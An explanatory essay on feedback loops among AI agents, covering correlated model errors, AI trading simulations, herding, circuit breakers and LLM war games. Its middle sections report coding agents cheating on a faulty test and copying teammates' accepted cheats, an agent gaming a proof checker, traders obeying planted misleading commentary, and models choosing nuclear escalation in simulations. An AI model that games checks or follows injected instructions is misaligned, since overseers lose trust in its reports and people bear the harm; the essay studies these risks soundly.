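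Whether growth continues therefore depends partly on what the systems are choosing. A fixed number of drivers is split between two roads, so the errors of the 20 navigation apps would keep growing by half each day only until the bridge was empty on some days. The models that Piliouras and Yu studied also divide a fixed total weight between pieces of information. An order size, a bid or a number of probes has no such natural limit.

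Swings can also strengthen the reactions that cause them. Bielawski and colleagues expect drivers to react more sharply as delays get longer. In the two-road game, this would raise *a*, which would widen the swing and lengthen the average delay again. The share would stay within its limits, but the average delay would rise towards its maximum.

A bounded swing in one system can also start an escalation in another. Suppose the 1,200 drivers are instead requests to two servers, each of which can handle 700 at a time. An even split of 600 each is safe, but the swing sends about 1,115 to one server, which leaves more than 400 unanswered. If the programs send these again, the total load rises, which also raises *a* and widens the next swing. This chain could begin in a system whose average load looked safe, though it combines two separate models, and its speed would depend on how quickly the programs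 retry.

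## Do AI agents act alike, and does that destabilise what they share?

In those models, the researchers gave most of the drivers and forecasters the same learning rule. Companies that deploy AI agents can choose among several developers' language models, so their agents might differ enough for many of their errors to cancel out. One way to test this is to compare the language models' wrong answers.

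### Wrong answers in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten choices, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

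Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because question writers include wrong answers that look right, and two unrelated people would often choose the same one. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the 71-model set, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models shared a company, and about 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher.

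Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of that difference would arise even without errors, because any competent ranking would put less suitable applicants low.

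Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with the measure

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose each question has four options and each model gets 70% right. Unrelated models would both be right on 49% of questions and would pick the same wrong answer on another 3%, so chance agreement is 52%. If the two models actually agree on 76%, they exceed chance by 24 percentage points out of a possible 48, so κ is 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

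Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate the models, the higher κ was. This trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and its cause is still unknown. The test covered only multiple-choice questions, whereas agents mostly write text and take actions.

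A more recent test shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

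### Do similar models trade alike?

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined whether the similarity carries over from answers to trades. They gave seven models 64 trading situations that differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. Each model responded five times to each situation, and the researchers averaged its responses. They then split each action into two parts:

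action = λ × (value − price) + remainder

λ measures how strongly a model trades to close the gap between a share's value and its price. The remainder is the part of the trade that comes from anything else, such as a response to a trend or to an analyst's opinion. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, a model with a λ of 1.2 would buy 24 units to close the gap. If it buys 30, the remainder is 6.

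As in the variance formula for correlated systems, averaging more models cannot remove the part of the remainders that they share. The variance of one model's remainder was 0.021, and the average over many models could not fall below 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. On this measure, the average of any number of these models is at most about as steady as the average of two independent ones.

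The correlation between two models' remainders rose with their average capability, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by a ranking based on people's votes. Sharing a provider made no significant difference to the correlation. They concluded that buying models from more companies would not remove the main source of similarity.

Seven models are a small basis for that conclusion. They form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent. The reported significance levels match a calculation that treats the pairs as independent, which overstates the certainty. One weak model that traded erratically would lower the correlation in six pairs and could create much of the trend.

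The evidence on providers is even weaker. The paper lists scores for eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three same-company pairs. Three pairs are hardly enough to show that the provider doesn't matter, and Kim and colleagues, who studied far more models, found that it matters a little.

The remainder may also reflect a good reason to buy, such as a favourable analyst's report, so it is not the same thing as error. The straight-line formula can itself create a correlation between the models' remainders. If every model limits its order when the gap is very large, the formula is wrong in the same direction for all of them.

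### A market of AI traders

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single share for 100 rounds. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. At first, all the traders were "noise traders", which place random orders. The researchers replaced more and more of them with copies of one language model and ran each mix five times. In each round, the price changed by

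δ × (units bought − units sold)/number of traders

where δ is the price impact. For all three models tested, the average distance between price and true value, called the tracking error, fell steadily as AI traders replaced noise traders.

| Model | Strength of correction, λ | Tracking error with only AI traders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
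| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

The AI traders provided negative feedback by buying when the share was too cheap and selling when it was too expensive. If every trader's order is λ times the gap, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − δλ, the same rule that applied to the program that removed surplus servers. With a δ of 0.5, for example, the model with the highest λ would shrink the gap to about a quarter each round, and the model with the lowest λ would shrink it to about 43%.

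A larger price impact could make the strongest correction destabilising. At a δ of 1.5, the model with the highest λ, which tracked the value best in this simulation, would multiply the gap by −1.27, so the swings would grow until the traders ran out of cash or shares. The lowest λ would multiply the gap by −0.73, and the swings would die out.

In a second experiment, every AI trader also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version, the commentary was mixed and generic, and the AI traders still tracked the true value better than noise traders did. In the other, all eight pieces claimed the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the AI traders to trade on a lower estimate. The tracking error then rose with the share of AI traders, reaching five to seven times the level with noise traders alone.

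With the generic commentary, every order from an AI trader pushed the price towards the true value. With the misleading commentary, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

This result partly measures how readily the agents follow instructions. The commentary included an instruction about which estimate to use, and an agent that followed it would value a $120 share at about $94. A market full of such agents would push the price towards $94 and hold it there, a large and lasting error that would not require the agents to react to one another. The commentary also stayed the same whatever the price did, so it was not part of a feedback loop. In real markets, commentators often turn gloomier as prices fall, which could create such a loop, but the experiment did not include that.

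The experiment by Ross and colleagues also did not separate the effect of agents being wrong from the effect of their all being wrong in the same direction. That would have required a version in which commentary misled different agents in different directions. All the AI traders in a run were copies of one model, so the experiment did not test whether models from different companies fail together. Each mix of traders was run only three times.

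The most capable of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the largest tracking error in the first experiment and the most wrong-way orders in the second. That fits the paper's title, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Ross and colleagues add that real markets contain many linked assets and traders who adapt, both of which could make the effects stronger or weaker.

### Why AI traders can herd less and still move together

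Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, found more reassuring results in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They studied herding, in which traders ignore their own information and follow the crowd. They repeated with four language models an experiment that earlier researchers had run with 32 financial professionals. In its simplest version, a share is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

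The AI agents followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. In the two main versions, the AI agents never herded, but the difference was small because the professionals herded in only about 5% or 6% of decisions. More of the gap came from professionals who traded against the crowd, did not trade at all, or acted on only one of the two possible signals.

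The agents avoided herding mainly because they ignored what other traders had done, even when that information was useful. In a later presentation under the same title, Hansen and Lee (2026) give an example in which four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the share at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so buying was the better choice after either signal.

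When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximising profit, the agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15.0. Trading firms would have good reason to add similar guidance, so the absence of herding under the original instructions may not reflect how the models would behave when firms use them.

The colour of the signals, normally neutral, could also mislead the models. When Hansen and Lee showed good news in green and bad news in red, the agents followed their signals 99% of the time. With the colours swapped, the figure fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the agents sold on good news and bought on bad. If many firms used these models, one confusing data format could mislead all of them on the same day.

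Other experiments also found that AI traders were steadier than people but more like one another. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), AI agents kept prices near fundamental value in a type of market where people usually create bubbles, and their final results varied less than people's. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes found that AI agents broadly reproduced the difference in how people behave in markets with positive and negative feedback, but again varied less than people do.

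Agents can herd less and still act more alike, because herding depends on how they treat one another's actions, while similarity also depends on the information they share. Suppose that 100 agents always trust their own signal, which is right 70% of the time. If each receives a separate signal about a share worth buying, about 70 buy and 30 sell. If all receive the same signal, there is a 70% chance that they all buy and a 30% chance that they all sell. Nobody herds in either case. Hansen and Lee gave their agents separate signals, whereas Ross and colleagues gave theirs the same commentary.

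Real markets may often resemble the second case. In a presentation commenting on the Federal Reserve study, the economist Haoyang Liu pointed out that almost all the information available to AI is public (Liu, in *AI and Financial Stability*). Liu also noted that the professionals' results date from before 2009 and asked whether the people who train these models had simply taught them not to herd.

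Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for agents within one organisation in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same input. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors. Only conformity bias is itself a feedback loop, but agents that never herd can still form one if falling prices force them to sell. A market of AI traders could therefore have fewer bubbles than a market of human traders but move more sharply when a source the AI traders share is wrong.

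### Cheating that spreads between agents

Trading agents influence one another through a price, but agents that write software together can read one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments to test whether cheating spreads this way. The experiments involved about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round.

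The agents wrote code for problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone.

Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code. If the record contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then found a cheat in the record also cheated.

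Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission, and that they also learn a method that works from the record. Learning from the record would explain why a cheat still spreads after being rejected.

Most of these experiments measured a one-step influence. Vaid placed a cheat in the record and an agent responded, but the response did not feed back, so even a rate of 94% does not show a loop. In the experiment with 12 networks of 256 agents, by contrast, each agent worked on a problem over several rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbours. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the other 191, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

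On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, a factor of about 1.4 per round. The links between neighbours also suggest a gain above 1. A cheater has on average about 4.5 neighbours that are not planted. If each becomes 42 percentage points more likely to cheat, one cheater leads to about 1.9 more. This is a rough upper estimate, because many of those neighbours would also have had other cheaters next to them.

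For that problem, the number of cheaters probably grew through a feedback loop with a gain above 1, at least for three rounds. Neighbours saw each other's code, so an agent's influence on its neighbours could come back to affect it. The loop led more agents to cheat but did not make each cheat more serious, and the number of cheaters could not grow further once every agent was cheating.

Some of the growth had another cause. In a network with 191 agents that were not planted, 11% is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheaters cannot have copied it. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that agents with no cheat to copy still cheated 14% of the time when their record showed six honest teammates failing the test, but never when the record was empty.

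The spread of cheating also depended heavily on the task. In the networks that worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule despite the planted cheater. If the overall comparison of 44% with 2% includes those networks, part of the difference comes from the problem rather than the neighbours. The experiments that placed a cheat directly in the record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

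All the agents in these networks used one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and other models behaved differently. When the record contained an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If half the agents in a network never copied a cheat, a gain of 1.4 would fall to about 0.7 and the cheating would tend to die out. But models from the same company may not always reduce cheating in this way. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which another Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

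### What has happened outside these experiments

Cheating has also spread among agents when nobody planted it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a mathematics project in which one agent found a way to make the proof checker accept unproved statements. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false ones. If the proofs had been valid, the library would have spread useful methods in the same way.

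METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in August 2026 that many agents in a test had joined the same unsanctioned action. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly such behaviour spreads. The agents most likely to find the others' messages were already exploring ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion.

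These were research projects and tests. For financial markets, the fullest recent official assessment is *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), by the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. It ranks the features of AI that could make a crisis worse, with the difficulty of monitoring AI as the most important, the use of similar models third and speed fifth.

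Cecchetti and colleagues expect similar models to amplify reactions to news, but note that the problem is older than AI. Risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four suppliers provide more than half of financial risk management software. They also judge that flash crashes have done limited damage so far, since prices soon recovered and few institutions suffered. They worry that AI could make slower parts of the financial system react as fast as markets do in a flash crash.

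American officials have been similarly cautious. In November 2025 a Federal Reserve governor said that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability, and a Federal Reserve speech in June 2026 also covered both benefits and risks. According to Hansen and Lee, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee emphasises the danger of relying on a few providers, while the Financial Stability Board, an international body, emphasises the widespread use of similar models. The International Monetary Fund reports that herding is among the risks people cite most often.

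Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, express this concern mathematically. In their model, agents that share an underlying language model face a common risk that adding more agents cannot reduce, and the harm grows if the agents also defer to one another. They recommend limiting dependence on any single language model before problems occur. That would help less if Ross and colleagues are right that capable models from different companies behave alike. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and leave it to others to estimate them from real deployments.

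Such estimates would need data that hardly exist yet. Hansen and Lee said in June 2026 that AI adoption was still at an early stage and that its effects on whole markets had yet to appear. Cecchetti and colleagues call for better information on how much the financial sector uses AI. Without it, a supervisor who saw many firms sell at once could not easily tell whether they had used similar models, read the same news or reacted to one another's sales.

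## Could automated defences escalate against each other?

With weapons, it is even harder to tell whether automated systems are reacting to each other or share the same tendency, because militaries publish far less than stock exchanges do. The best-known warning comes from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who drew an analogy with flash crashes in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). He argued that competition for speed could lead to a "flash war", in which fighting escalates faster than people can control it.

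### The flash-war argument

Two rival states might let weapons or network defences respond to threats without waiting for a person, since the slower side might lose. Each would keep its rules of response secret to prevent the enemy from exploiting them, so neither could test how the two sets of rules would interact. Once a clash began, the machines would exchange moves faster than officers could follow. Regulators can halt trading in a share whose price moves too quickly, but Scharre points out that nobody can halt both sides of a battle in this way.

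Some of these steps have better support than others. The AWS outage and the ultrafast price spikes show that automated systems can act faster than the people overseeing them can respond. Rival militaries normally keep secrets from each other, and no world authority can order both to stop, though each state can still stop its own machines. States mostly keep secret how much retaliation they allow their machines without approval, so the first step is partly an assumption.

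The argument also requires a loop gain above 1, and none of these steps establishes that. Speed shortens each round but doesn't make the next response larger. If each side fired eight shots for every ten it received, faster machines would only end the exchange sooner.

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest that responses might grow because escalating may be the best move for a system built to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the other side does, even though both sides end up worse off. That is plausible for a system designed to win a single battle, but designers could penalise actions that widen a war. Brown, Gould and Hamilton doubt that human approval would help much, because a commander with only minutes to respond may simply accept the machine's recommendation.

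They also cite the crash of 2010 as a case of fast trading programs driving prices down. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because the fast traders mostly kept to their usual pattern that day.

### When a counter-measure looks like an attack

The argument also applies to computer networks. "Active cyber defence" can include hacking back, in which a defence traces an intrusion and attacks the systems it came from. *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (Defense One, 2015) describes how this could become a loop. Country A breaks into Country B's network to steal information, and B's defence automatically attacks A's servers. Nothing in the traffic shows that B meant this as a defence, so A's defence treats it like any other attack and attacks B in return.

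The exchange could then cross automatic red lines, limits above which a defence also retaliates against new networks. Suppose that each defence normally answers every 100 attacks with 80, but above 500 attacks a minute it also retaliates against a second network and answers every 100 with 160. A burst of 400 attacks in a minute brings 320 in reply, then 256, and the exchange dies out. A burst of 600 brings 960, then 1,536, then 2,458, and the exchange keeps growing.

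Defense One adds that people who noticed the loop might not dare to stop it, because the first country to stop hacking back would leave itself exposed. But that country could still block attacks, so it would be more exposed only if hacking back protects a network better than blocking does. The scenario is hypothetical, and the article says that hacking back was extremely difficult and was neither current nor planned US policy.

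### A war game with human players

War games provide some evidence. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak et al., 2020) reports on one in which the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had. If more autonomy signals more resolve, a state that wants to look determined has a reason to remove the people who could stop an exchange.

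The study was exploratory. The designers of any such game decide how its machines behave, so the outcome partly reflects their assumptions. Unintended escalation can also come from one machine acting too soon, so the finding alone does not show a feedback loop between the two sides' machines.

### Eight nations run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues replaced the players with AI agents. Eight agents, all using the same language model, ran imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. The study compared five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which are now mainly of historical interest. Each day, agents chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers scored peaceful actions at −2, posturing at 4, violent escalation at 28 and nuclear escalation at 60. They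 ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

In every condition, the average score was higher at the end than at the start, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 had the largest increase, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the scenario with no initial incident. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7% of its actions.

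Much of this could have happened without the agents reacting to one another. Average scores were already positive after the first turn, before the agents had seen one another's moves. Military capacity rose steadily in every scenario, which Rivera and colleagues took as a sign of an arms race. But it would rise just as steadily if each agent added one unit a day regardless of what its neighbours did.

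The increase in GPT-3.5's score is more suggestive, because its actions became more severe over time. One GPT-3.5 agent's explanation for launching a nuclear attack also mentioned a rival's new nuclear weapons. That looks like a reaction, though a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both chose simultaneously from 30 options, knowing what the other had done on earlier turns. Each option had a hidden number: 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for threatening major cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns.

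Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and none chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After one side made a nuclear-level move, the other reduced its level only 25% of the time. The remaining 75% includes opponents that stayed at the same level, so this does not establish a gain above 1.

The same scenario, a test of a state's loyalty to its allies, turned out very differently depending on who was playing:

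| Players | Highest level reached by either side | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | 125 | 40 |

GPT-5.2's own level never exceeded 250 in this scenario, so the peak of 575 in its game against Claude was Claude's. GPT-5.2 peaked at 125 against itself and at most 250 against Claude, the more aggressive opponent. With only one game per pairing, that difference could be chance.

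Deadlines had a larger effect. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so the effects of deadline and story are hard to separate. One story included a warning that the opponent was about to launch a nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

The scoring also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the higher level took territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. To win, a model had to choose a higher level than its opponent, much as bordeebook's program always priced the fly book above its rival's copy. The rules therefore contributed part of the gain in any feedback loop in these games.

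A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises another rule, which gave moves at nuclear level a 5–15% chance of an accident that raised them by one to three steps. Accidents never lowered a move. They happened 46 times in the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that such games show how language models behave, not how human leaders would. They suspect that models escalate because the published writing on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about backing down.

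*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers a different explanation. League and Dawson ran a similar crisis with AI players that set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The two states avoided war, even after one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When Red was instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered. Neither explanation requires a feedback loop, because a model's training or its orders could make it aggressive whatever the opponent does.

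### A passive opponent and a reactive one

Researchers could separate the two causes by running the same system against an opponent that never reacts and then against one that does. Suppose an agent's escalation level on each turn is a fixed starting level plus a multiple of its opponent's last level, while the passive opponent always stays at 0.

| Agent | Against a passive opponent | Against a copy of itself |
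|---|---|---|
| Starts at 100 and ignores its opponent | 100 | 100 |
| Starts at 20 and adds 0.8 times the opponent's level | 20 | approaches 100 |
| Starts at 20 and adds 1.2 times the opponent's level | 20 | rises to the highest level available |

The final level in games between copies doesn't distinguish the first agent from the second. Games against the passive opponent do, because the second agent's level falls to 20. But they don't distinguish the second agent from the third, so both tests are necessary.

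*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of the instructions affects a model's choice. Nine rounds of rising tension are fixed in advance and the model decides only the tenth, so it cannot influence the earlier rounds and no feedback loop can form. The same design could measure how strongly a model reacts by using several recorded opponents that differ only in how aggressive they are.

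All the players in Payne's tournament were live models, but its accidents could provide a rough substitute for this test. The accidents raised some moves at random, and the opponent could not tell that a move was accidental. If opponents escalated further after these moves than after similar moves without an accident, the difference would measure their reaction. An analyst would have to compare turns with the same accident risk, and with only 46 accidents the estimate would be imprecise.

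League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and how players choose moves. Adding a passive and a reactive opponent would give eight combinations, or 400 games with 50 runs per combination.

### Why a battlefield differs from a market

A trading program can send thousands of orders at almost no cost, but missiles are slow and scarce. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each and answer every missile with two. One missile leads to salvos of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and then the exchange ends because neither side can fire 128. With ten minutes between salvos, this takes an hour, which gives leaders time to step in, but if they don't, the two states will have fired 127 missiles.

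This objection is weaker for cyberattacks, which programs can copy and send within milliseconds. But an attack needs a vulnerability in its target, and the defender may fix that vulnerability after the first attack.

States often have time to wait, whereas a trading firm that hesitates may lose the trade. In 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Defense One describes how the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and thought a real attack would involve more missiles. He did not pass on the alert, which turned out to be false. Waiting is harder when a state fears it will lose its forces or territory within minutes, as in Brown, Gould and Hamilton's example of a warning that paratroopers are on their way to Taiwan.

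Layers of command also slow responses. According to an article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, President Trump ordered a strike after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, and the United States used cyberattacks instead. But human approval can become a formality, according to the same article, which cites reports that people spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target suggested by Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. Lavender was used to choose targets, not to react to another automated defence, but the reports suggest that an approval step may add little.

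Payne says that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and according to RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, their main effect will be on how people think about escalation. Language models that advise leaders could still be part of an escalation loop if leaders on both sides followed their advice, but the loop would run at human speed.

Automation might even lower the gain. The Forge describes war games and surveys by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which the loss of a drone drew milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. Supporters of automation add that machines don't tire and can reduce human error. But the article argues that commanders take more risks when no crew is in danger, and that people often miss errors made by the machines they supervise. Both sides could be right, because drones could cause more incidents while making each one less likely to escalate.

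One of the article's cases did escalate, after an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria in February 2018. Israel shot it down and attacked the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. Using a drone may have made the incursion easier, but Israel's leaders chose to retaliate.

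None of the incidents cited by Defense One, Brown, Gould and Hamilton or The Forge is a documented case of two automated military defences escalating against each other. They involve human decisions, a single faulty system or civilian software. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that such escalation has never happened, because a state whose defences had briefly attacked a rival's would have little reason to announce it.

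## What keeps such loops in check?

A stock exchange can break a feedback loop by stopping all its traders at once, but nobody can do the same to both sides of a battle. Other remedies leave the systems running and make their reactions smaller, slower or less alike.

### Stopping everyone at once

The United States introduced a market-wide trading halt, or circuit breaker, in 1988, on the advice of the Brady Commission. Under the current rules, all trading in shares and related contracts stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13% and ends for the day at 20%. A pause interrupts any loop between falling prices and automatic selling, and it gives buyers time to arrive.

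The trading-halt rule did not stop the decline when it was first used, on 27 October 1997. A 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index halted trading for half an hour from 2:36 p.m. Prices fell rapidly once trading resumed, and at 3:30 the index's loss reached the next limit, 550 points, which closed the market for the day. Regulators later replaced the point limits with wider limits set in percentages.

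South Korea's exchange also has a milder device called a sidecar, which stops only program trading. It takes effect for five minutes when futures on the KOSPI 200 share index have been down at least 5% for a minute, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The exchange's circuit breaker stops all trading for 20 minutes when the main index falls 8%. On 6 November 2026 the exchange used it for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

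Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes a day in July when a sidecar paused program trading, but the index still went on to fall by 8%. Such a pause cannot help much if investors are selling because of the news, and that day they were worried about oil prices and interest rates.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

China tried a circuit breaker for four days in January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market. On 4 January, the index reached the first limit, then reached the second only seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that day. Wang, Kim and colleagues conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts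 failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices.

One explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it, and their sales bring it closer. The remedy then creates its own positive feedback loop. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* how this can happen even when nobody panics.

In their model, an optimistic investor borrows to buy shares from a pessimistic one. Suppose the optimist values a share at $100 and the pessimist at $90. If they are equally rich, the price without a halt is about $95, the average of the two. But an investor who has bought shares with borrowed money can't sell them during a halt if the news gets worse. The optimist therefore cuts back as the halt approaches, and by the time it begins, the price has fallen to the $90 the pessimist will pay.

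The drop is larger when the pessimist has less money. If the optimist holds 90% of the wealth, the price without a halt is $99, so the drop is $9 instead of $5. In a 2017 draft, Chen and colleagues called this result surprising. They also warned regulators against choosing a limit from price records that predate the rule. Prices fell to a given limit less often when traders had no halt to anticipate, so those records understate how often the new rule will stop the market.

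The basic model's assumptions are unfavorable to circuit breakers. Trading halts last until the end of the day, which traders fear more than a 15-minute pause, and the model includes no panics or malfunctioning programs that a halt could stop. Even so, a tighter limit in the model makes very large daily price swings less common and medium-sized ones more common.

Chen and colleagues also examined trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market came closer to a halt, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely and trading increased, as the model predicts. But a market that has already fallen by 6% is likely to be turbulent anyway, so it is hard to separate the effects of fear of the halt from those of the bad news.

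Evidence from March 2020, when the pandemic triggered four American halts in ten days, is divided. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges reports that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders had held back from aggressive trading just before them. The federation represents exchanges, which run these halts, and markets may have calmed without them. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues studied nine halts in six countries that month. Price moves sped up before the limit, as the magnet effect implies, but in most cases trading volume fell. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) finds that limits can slow price moves as prices approach them.

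The magnet effect is therefore plausible but far from universal, and the choice of limit probably matters a lot. China's second limit was only two percentage points beyond its first, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry. Hui Chen, interviewed in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, recommends wider limits in markets where prices normally move more. He also recommends that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone.

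### Pauses for a single share

Market-wide halts are difficult to study because they are rare. Pauses in single shares are common, but comparing paused shares with others is misleading because pauses happen when prices are already turbulent. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, avoided this problem by using the Tokyo Stock Exchange's price limits, which are set in yen. A limit of 30 yen, for example, is 3% of the price of a 1,000-yen share but only 2% of a 1,500-yen one, so the same bad news may pause the second share and not the first, for reasons unrelated to either company.

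A study of Japan's 500 most valuable listed companies from 2014 to 2021 found that about 9% of daily openings involved a pause, typically of three minutes. Pauses reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders can still place orders during a Tokyo pause, and many used the time to bet against the initial move. On 13 March 2020, Toyota shares would have opened at 5,850 yen without a pause. Trading started nine minutes later at 5,926 yen, after new orders raised the price.

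The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when a loop is most dangerous. Most of the pauses also came at the morning opening, so the results may not apply to a sudden fall in mid-afternoon. An earlier study of Nasdaq by Hautsch and Horvath, which Kasahara and Yamada discuss, found higher volatility after pauses. However, it compared trading before and after the exchange adopted pauses, so other changes in the market between those periods may have affected the result.

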